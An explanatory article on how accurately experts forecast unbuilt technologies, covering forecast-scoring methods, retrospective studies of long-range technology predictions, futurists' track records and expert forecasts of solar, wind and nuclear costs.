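# How accurate are expert judgments about technologies that have not yet been built?

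## What is being judged, and how can the judgment be scored?

Governments, companies and research funders often have to make decisions about a technology before it exists. A ministry considering subsidies for a new type of reactor needs some idea of what the electricity will cost, and a space agency needs some idea of how often a launcher that has never flown will fail. They have no finished system to measure, so they ask people who know the field.

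Attempts to make this practice orderly are fairly recent. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first one in 1975 and found big differences of opinion among its experts. Specialists in nuclear safety then developed formal methods, which spread to volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking. Analysts have been slower to check the experts' answers. They turn to experts when data are missing, so they rarely have anything to compare the judgments with at the time, and few go back to check later.

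### Four kinds of judgment

The simplest thing to ask is whether a system will exist, and by what date. In 2022 a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, as the Forecasting Research Institute recounts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

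Cost and performance are judged separately from timing, since a machine can arrive on time and still be too expensive to use. Abdulla (2014), in *Exploring the Deployment Potential of Small Modular Reactors*, asked sixteen nuclear specialists what it would cost to build two designs of small reactor, and used their answers to calculate what the electricity would cost. For the smaller, 45-megawatt design, the experts' middle estimates ran from $77 to $240 per megawatt-hour, a range so wide that at least some of them had to be badly wrong.

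Judgments of how often a system will fail need a unit, such as per flight, per year or per working life. For example, a forecast might give the chance that a new reactor will suffer core damage in a given year. People convert badly between units. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the arithmetic for nuclear war, which also applies to reactors. If the chance is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a century. People who average the yearly chances get 1%, and people who add them get 100%. Low failure rates also take many trials to measure. A launcher that fails once in 100 flights has an 82% chance of completing its first twenty without loss, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 99.8% chance,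 so twenty flights without loss are only weak evidence of which rate is correct.

The last kind of judgment is about how the system will affect health, employment or security once people use it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for instance, were asked about future labour force participation in the rich countries of the OECD, as one indicator of AI's impact. Such judgments require experts to foresee both the technology and how firms, workers and governments will respond to it. Colson and Cooke warn that expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour may not exist.

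### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask one expert for a best guess. A survey puts the same questions to many people, who answer separately. In a Delphi panel, experts answer over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's estimates and reasons and may revise their own, in the hope that they will converge. Analysts who elicit ranges ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high value, usually the values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. The analysts can then average the ranges, or give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. A forecasting tournament gives the same questions to many competitors and ranks them by accuracy once the answers are known. The 2022 tournament included both domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, and superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts,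 usually on political and economic questions.

Expert elicitation is any formal procedure for obtaining such judgments as numbers, mostly probabilities or ranges. The engineer Granger Morgan, one of its leading practitioners, cautions in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to scientific research.

### Scoring a probability

Someone who gave an event a 70% chance was not necessarily wrong if it did not happen, so scoring uses many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Lower scores are better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

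A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not. Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% to everything and score 0.25 every time. A forecaster who always says 80% beats that only if the events happen more than 65% of the time. The average is 0.16 if eight out of ten happen and 0.34 if only five do.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) squared the errors so that forecasters could not improve their scores by "playing the system". Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by stating 100%.

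Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. It rained more often when they gave higher probabilities, but they needed to lower their probabilities across the whole scale.

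But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still provide almost no information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but clearly more useful. The second also has the better Brier score, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099, but both scores look excellent next to the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%, merely because the questions concern unlikely events. Someone who always states the correct frequency b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of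 the time. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

### Scoring a range

For costs, dates and speeds, experts usually give ranges, which can be scored by coverage: the share of true values that fall inside them. Suppose an engineer gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. On average, one should miss. Colson and Cooke calculate that if these really are 90% ranges, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The same calculation for six or more misses gives about 0.00015, or one chance in nearly 7,000. If six of the engineer's ranges miss, it is reasonable to conclude that they were not 90% ranges, and that anyone who planned a budget around them was taking far more risk than the stated 90% implied.

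The calculation assumes ten independent quantities. If all ten depend on, say, the price of steel, one surprise can produce six misses together.

Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, because an expert can achieve it just by giving very wide ranges. A fair assessment therefore has to consider width as well as coverage. Colson and Cooke give the example of estimating the share of a population that has been exposed to a hazard. A range from 3% to 90% will probably contain the true value but is almost useless to a health ministry, while a range from 5% to 10% would be useful if it is right.

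### Compared with what?

A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is very accurate but takes no talent. Meteorologists therefore separate accuracy from skill, which the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as accuracy relative to some unskilled reference forecast. In the group's guide, 83% of the rain forecasts for an invented year are correct, but someone who never forecast rain would have been correct 71% of the time.

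One such reference is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). Brier's paper contains a small example with ten forecasts and rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasters scored just under 0.10. They would have scored 0.21 by saying 30% every time and 0.22 by saying 20%, a plausible long-run frequency, so they clearly knew something about the particular days. (The figures in the paper are twice as large because Brier counted the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain".)

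For technology, the two most useful reference forecasts are "no change" and trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past trend without any expert judgment about the future. Suppose a battery costs $100 today and has become 10% cheaper every year. An expert predicts a price of $70 in five years, and the actual price turns out to be $60. The expert was off by $10, while "no change" was off by $40. But extrapolating the trend would have given $59, which is off by only $1. Comparing the expert's forecast only with "no change" would make it look more insightful than it was.

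These simple rules are harder to beat than they look. They did well in the 2022 tournament partly because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues add that a fair test of expertise needs moderately difficult questions. Naming the US president 25 years ahead is too hard for anyone, and seeing that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to build nuclear weapons was too easy to require expertise.

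An unbuilt system creates a further problem because it has no history. A "no change" forecast is easy to make about whether the system will exist by some date (it predicts that it will not), but a cost trend or a failure rate has to come from similar older technologies, and somebody has to choose which ones. A new small reactor might be compared with large reactors, submarine reactors or factory-built gas turbines. The quality of the comparison depends on this choice, which is itself an expert judgment.

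### Why the records are hard to read

Many of the systems are never built, so estimates of their cost cannot be scored. Abdulla's experts gave their cost estimates by 2014. The US regulator approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor only in September 2026, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) identifies it as a GE Vernova Hitachi design, which the experts had not priced. After twelve years, there is still no actual cost to compare with their estimates. Leaving out unbuilt projects probably also biases the sample of estimates that can be scored. Investors tend to drop projects that look expensive, so projects whose costs were underestimated will be overrepresented among those completed.

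Other judgments depend on a condition. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) found that experts expected doubling public research spending to lower the cost of nuclear power by 8% on average. Nobody can score this forecast unless governments double the spending, and even then one would have to know what the cost would have been without the increase.

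Many forecasts are hard to score because their wording is vague. Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found few. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is not, because it came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Most of the old forecasts also lack any stated confidence, and without it we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated, having claimed 50%, or overconfident, having claimed 90%. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if the right statistics are missing. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, the graders found two sources that disagreed substantially,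 one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a way to avoid unclear wording called the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. Their own question about countries that "officially declare" nuclear weapons still led to disputes, and they re-scored the forecasts under other interpretations to see whether the results changed.

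When a forecast is worded vaguely, the grader has to interpret it, usually already knowing what happened. Another 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A grader could mark it correct by pointing to chess computers, or wrong by pointing to what computers still could not do in 2000. Hindsight also affects which questions get into the sample. Paleka and colleagues examined question sets that researchers had written from news reports after the events, and found one about a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Using only questions that already have answers can also bias the sample. Any question about whether fusion power will arrive "before 2050" that has been settled by today must have been answered yes, because it cannot be answered no until 2050. Requiring known outcomes can also leave few questions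 to score. At the first evaluation of the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If engineers warn that a valve is likely to fail and the agency replaces it, a successful flight does not show that the warning was wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions that a forecast can influence which products a firm develops or advertises. An optimistic forecast may then come true because it attracted funding.

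A long list of questions may contain only a few independent tests of a forecaster's accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election, so a forecaster who assumed the right winner would have looked very accurate on all of them. Similarly, scores on several AI tests tend to rise together, so a person who underestimates the general pace of progress will get them all wrong, and those errors are closer to one mistake than to several separate ones. A forecaster may therefore win a single contest through one lucky guess. The winner of a 2022 contest acknowledged choosing answers to win rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

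Finally, judging forecasters by famous cases can be badly misleading. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing ones that look foolish. Lerch and colleagues show the problem with a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with about 95% of them between −2 and 2. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it, while a second always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the first was off by 0.64 on average and the second by 2.51. But among the largest 5% of outcomes, the kind that make the news, the first was off by 1.35 and the second by only 1.16, so the worse forecaster would look better to anyone who checked only those cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends sorting forecasts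 by what people predicted rather than by what happened. For example, an evaluator would collect everything to which people gave about a 10% chance, including the many cases that nobody remembers, and count how often it came true.

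## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

One way to avoid being misled by famous cases is to check every forecast in a collection of old ones. A handful of researchers have done this for technology since the 1970s. Their results range from 14% to 89% correct, and much of that spread comes from which forecasts they collected and how they graded them. Most of the forecasts come from books and reports and don't include probabilities, so the researchers could count correct forecasts but could not compute Brier scores.

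### Forecasts made between 1890 and 2000

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made during that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, but predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and specific expertise in the subject made no difference.

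In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list independently. An item counted as correct if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-highest of five grades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% were correct by that standard. Satellite broadcasts direct to homes and pervasive business use of computers were among the items with the best grades, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among those with the worst. When Albright sorted the items into nine fields, about 80% were correct in computers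 and communication, and no other field did better than 50%.

Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, which is rare in forecasts of this age. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five (probabilities between 17% and 83%). They must therefore have put the items on the main list above 83%. If so, they were badly overconfident.

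Kott and Perconti (2018), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true".

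The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing scored 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50. The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, 36 of the information forecasts and 30 of the physical ones were correct, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0044). If half-true forecasts count as wrong, the numbers correct fall to 32 and 27, and the evidence for a difference is weaker (p = 0.035). Both p-values are probably somewhat too low, because Kott and Perconti seem to have chosen these two groups after seeing the averages for seven narrower categories.

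The physical group also contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. At most one forecast in each pair can be right. But leaving out all four forecasts would raise the physical average only to about 0.7, so the contradictions explain little of the gap.

### Method and time horizon

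Albright's panel and the Army scientists checked whether a technology had arrived by a deadline. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also measured how close the forecast date was. The project, done for the US Department of Defense, checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead.

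Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the largest number of events that eventually happened. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

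Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, one member of the team. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of at least ten years, drawn from 16 documents on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology. Of 761 usable forecasts, Mullins could check 435. This time the success rate barely varied with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%.

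The rule gives a 10-year forecast a 6-year window and a 30-year forecast an 18-year window, so equal success rates do not mean equal precision. The comparison of methods is also weaker than it looks, because 60 of the 61 forecasts classed as expert opinion came from a single report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. A different panel might have done much better or worse.

Mullins's figures do not show that experts beat an uninformed guess, although Mullins concluded that every method did. With outliers removed, experts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with an estimated 21% for random guessing. The statistical test did not show that experts were worse than guessing, and Mullins took this as evidence that they were better.

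The follow-up also did not confirm that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. In the trimmed sample, 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. Mullins also reported that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but that finding covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts that could be compared with an actual date. It leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because the error in years cannot be calculated for an invention that never appears.

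### Delphi panels

The RAND report of 1964 was an early Delphi study. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it asked participants for breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Mullins checked 61 of the report's forecasts, and fewer than one in five succeeded. The wording of the question may help explain this, because it encourages people to list what they hope for. Some forecasts were also hard to interpret. One was that the military would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had already carried bazookas since 1942.

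Another panel did much better. A 1981 Delphi study predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente judged 13 of the 18 predictions correct, or 72%, according to Kott and Perconti. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The panel therefore probably knew something, but 18 predictions about one field are limited evidence.

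### Why the hit rates differ so much

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Available by the deadline, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 on technology | 1–10; 11 or more | Date within 30% of the forecast period | About 38%; 14% |
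| Mullins | 435 on many subjects | 10 or more | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | Right about whether it would happen | 72% |

The choice of forecasts alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Fye's team found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts came true, while Mullins's follow-up found 37% using the same timing rule. The studies drew on different documents, and Open Philanthropy had chosen those for the follow-up partly for their analytical rigour. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to assess. They also removed the qualifications from those they kept, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which penalised cautious forecasters.

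Collections of this kind don't count the technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster who made three safe predictions and missed everything important would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti regard this omission as a serious limitation of their own study, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it predicted that never arrived.

How graders treat partial success matters just as much, as assessments of Kahn and Wiener's book show. Albright's panel accepted about 45% of the book's hundred innovations. The futurist Andy Hines, who tried to grade the same list strictly, found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so counting near misses would raise his figure to 74%. Mullins applied the timing rule to 32 forecasts from the book and found 12 successes, or 37.5%.

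The Army study's results also depend on how forecasts are scored. The score of 0.76 becomes 73% if only forecasts rated above half true count, and 81% if half-true ones count as well. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of forecasts pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting investment. That is a very easy test, which fusion power would have passed for decades without supplying any homes with electricity.

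A useful forecast can also fail a timing rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1967 that a machine would exist by 2000, and it appeared in 1980. A planner deciding whether to prepare for the machine would call the forecast correct, but it fails under the 30% rule because the machine arrived about ten years before the window opened. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, objects that the follow-up treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which leads to odd verdicts in many cases.

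### Scoring individual futurists

Graders disagree even more about individual futurists. Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, checked predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had been too vague to score. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu got his 7% figure by checking the same list Diamandis cited.

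The gap is so large that at least one of the two readings must be far from fair, and some of Kurzweil's predictions clearly failed. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu estimates that it was actually rising by 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide at the time, and the predicted acceleration never happened.

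Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, reached a more favorable verdict than Luu's about a different group. Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technology and clearly did not owe their fame to correct predictions. Arb scored hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks, and Karnofsky concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The verdicts may differ partly because Luu assessed popular futurists, who have reason to make exciting claims.

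Arb was not always lenient, however. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected. The first person orbited the Earth 12 years after the forecast, so the mark is defensible only if "space travel" means something more ambitious, such as regular passenger flights.

Futurists have the most room to be generous when they grade their own forecasts. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 from a book Hines co-wrote in 1997. One forecast was that energy use per person in the advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines conceded that this would not happen if present trends continued, but still rated it "on track" because people were becoming more conscious of limits. Hines later rated this group's forecasts about 67% accurate, well above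 the 49% Hines gave Kahn and Wiener's.

Luu did find some people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, and credits their deep knowledge of their subjects. These examples give little reason to reject Wise's finding that specific expertise didn't help. Luu picked these people from memory because they had done well, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Equally knowledgeable people who were wrong would be much less likely to come to mind.

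### Can anything be learned from these collections?

Muehlhauser concludes in the review for Open Philanthropy that we can learn very little from these forecasts, partly because of their vague wording and partly because nobody knows how difficult they were. If someone had asked a group of educated people in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, we could tell whether 45% was impressive. Fye's team and Mullins tried to account for difficulty by estimating how often a random guess would succeed, but Muehlhauser finds their estimates unconvincing.

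The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters were not assigned to methods at random, so a difference in accuracy between two methods may come from the people who used them or the questions they chose. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up it funded.

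These objections are strong against any overall hit rate and against the ranking of methods, but weaker against the gap between fields. Within each study the same rules applied to every field, so lenient rules would have tended to raise all the scores. Albright's eight graders also judged the whole list. The Army scientists graded only forecasts in their own fields, so more generous graders for information technologies could explain part of the gap in that study. But Albright's panel found the gap in a list from 1967, and the Army scientists found a similar one in forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though this is weaker support because they did not find a statistically significant effect of technology area as a whole.

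The forecasts about computing may have come true more often because they were safer. "Pervasive business use of computers" was a much less ambitious forecast than human hibernation. This matters less than it might seem for someone deciding how far to trust a forecast, because a field in which people can make safe forecasts thirty years ahead is in that sense more predictable. Albright attributes computing's better record to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost.

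Even so, a forecaster can easily extrapolate such a trend too far. Kurzweil based predictions on the growth of computing power, which was exponential, but he expected the growth itself to keep speeding up. Luu points out that semiconductor engineers at the time already expected performance gains to slow, for reasons covered even in undergraduate courses.

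## How well did experts predict the cost of new energy technologies?

Energy is a good field for testing whether steady trends make a technology predictable, because analysts publish costs year after year and several teams have compared expert forecasts with simple extrapolations. The experts made large errors in both directions. The costs of solar and wind power fell much faster than most of them expected, while nuclear power became more expensive.

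### How an energy elicitation works

An analyst might ask an expert for low, middle and high estimates of what a solar panel will cost per watt in 2030. In energy studies these are often the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so the true cost will fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high estimates 80% of the time.

Analysts often repeat the questions for several research budgets, because governments want to know what extra spending would achieve. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes how interviewers usually guard against overconfidence, by providing background data, talking to experts in person and asking what could push the cost outside the stated range. It also cites a synthesis of 13 elicitations, which found that all of them asked how research funding would affect costs but none discussed the effect of building more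 units.

### The learning curve

Technologies can become much cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The engineer Theodore Wright described this effect for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, also called the learning curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If a unit costs C₀ when manufacturers have made x₀ units, it costs C₀(x/x₀)^−b when they have made x units, and the fall per doubling is 1 − 2^−b. For a 20% fall, b is about 0.32.

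Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and its cost falls by 20%, known as the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. It will cost $80 after one doubling and about $11 after ten. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by about a thousand, which is feasible for solar panels but hardly for large reactors. With a learning rate of 10%, the panel would still cost $35 after ten doublings, and with 30% it would cost less than $3. Published learning rates for solar power range from 10% to 47%, according to Gambhir and colleagues, so a forecaster can get very different answers by choosing a different study.

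Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, whereas a generalised form of Moore's law has it falling by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by fitting each rule to early data and checking its forecasts against later data. Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. For forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

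These tests probably make the learning curve look somewhat more accurate than it would be in practice. They include only technologies with long cost records, so inventions that never reached the market are missing. When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), they also used the actual later production figures. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess how many solar panels the world would make by 2020.

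Even so, experts who overrode the learning curve did much worse. Teams that build large models of energy and climate often use Wright's law, but many added a "floor" below which they assumed costs would never fall. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, those average and actual rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. The modellers call such figures projections rather than forecasts, but the models inform the UN's climate panel and guide climate policy.

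### Experts compared with extrapolation

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of expert and model forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and observed costs, they generated forecasts from various past years using statistical models based on Wright's law and Moore's law, then compared both sets of forecasts with 2019 costs. Overall, the models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it.

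However, every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, which weakens the evidence that experts are generally too pessimistic about cost. The comparison between experts and models is less affected, because the same change affected both sets of forecasts.

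The experts also seem to have been overconfident. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The results for 2019 suggest that the experts did not know enough beyond what the trends showed to justify the narrower ranges.

A survey of experts on solar panels shows how quickly cost forecasts can become obsolete. Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 experts about 26 current and emerging types of panel. Fourteen of them gave detailed estimates of efficiency and price under four policy scenarios. Together, the answers suggested that at least one type would very probably reach a price of $1.20 per watt by 2030. Only 7 of the 18 experts thought it more likely than not that any type would reach $0.30 per watt by then.

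Solar panels were selling for less than $1.20 per watt by 2012 and less than $0.30 by about 2019. By 2024 wholesale prices were near $0.10. A single outcome cannot show whether 18 experts were well calibrated, but most of them seem to have badly underestimated the speed of change, since the price reached the target about eleven years early and then fell by another two-thirds.

### Two surveys of wind experts

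Wind power provides a more detailed test because researchers surveyed experts twice. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 experts about the levelised cost of energy, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a wind farm over all the electricity it produces. They published the results in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016).

In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), Wiser, Rand and colleagues then checked the forecasts. Between 2014 and 2019, the levelised cost fell by 28% to 36% for onshore wind and by 28% to 49% for offshore wind, depending on the data source. Both falls were far larger than the typical expert had expected, even in the low-cost case, which experts were supposed to set with only a 10% chance of a lower cost.

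Part of the gap arose because the survey had told experts to ignore interest rates and the price of materials, both of which fell. But Wiser and colleagues calculate that correcting for this narrows the onshore gap by only about 5% of the levelised cost. The survey had also offered a default figure for the cost in 2014, and some experts may have kept their answers too close to it. Other likely causes are that governments began to auction contracts, which put downward pressure on prices, and that the offshore industry matured quickly.

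Turbine size probably mattered as well. The experts had correctly named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, and they had predicted how large turbines would be by 2030. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, manufacturers had achieved 44% to 48% of the predicted growth, so the experts' error about size was much smaller than their error about cost. They understood the technology fairly well but were worse at predicting how a competitive market would affect its cost.

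Simple extrapolation would not have done better here. Onshore wind had a long-term learning rate of 10% to 20%, and the experts' middle forecasts were consistent with it, but the actual rate between 2014 and 2019 was 35% to 46%. Offshore wind became more expensive between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have given a forecast of rising costs. The experts correctly predicted that offshore costs would fall, although they greatly underestimated how far. The offshore forecast is an important exception to Meng and colleagues' overall result because it suggests that experts can sometimes recognise a turning point that past data do not show.

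Among the 2015 experts, the more accurate forecasts for offshore wind tended to come from a small group whom the organisers had identified beforehand as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to come from people with broad knowledge of markets or whole systems rather than of single components, and from those who knew several regions. The type of organisation the experts worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts had also given lower costs and a wider gap between their low and middle estimates, but this is little evidence of skill. Costs fell faster than nearly everyone expected, so lower forecasts were more accurate whether or not the experts had good reasons for them.

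The second survey, in 2020, drew 140 responses. The experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the first panel had predicted. Both panels predicted similar percentage falls, so the forecasts differed mainly because the second panel started from a lower cost. For onshore wind, the new forecasts implied a learning rate of about 13%, close to the old long-term trend.

The middle halves of the estimates from the two surveys barely overlap (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021, *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy*). A planner who used the spread of opinion in 2015 to measure uncertainty would therefore have been misled within five years. Experts can agree closely and all be wrong when they read the same reports and watch the same market.

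A newer test of extrapolation found an error in the same direction. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) fitted a learning curve to successive five-year periods of wind turbine costs and used it to forecast later costs. The forecasts tended to be higher than the actual costs, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Reactors and other large plants

Forecasters have usually underestimated the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Gambhir and colleagues compared more recent forecasts with the cost of building a plant since 2012 and found that costs rose faster than forecast, whether the forecasts came from expert elicitation, engineering assessment or learning curves. Their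 cost data are yearly estimates from the investment bank Lazard, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with the final accounts of finished plants.

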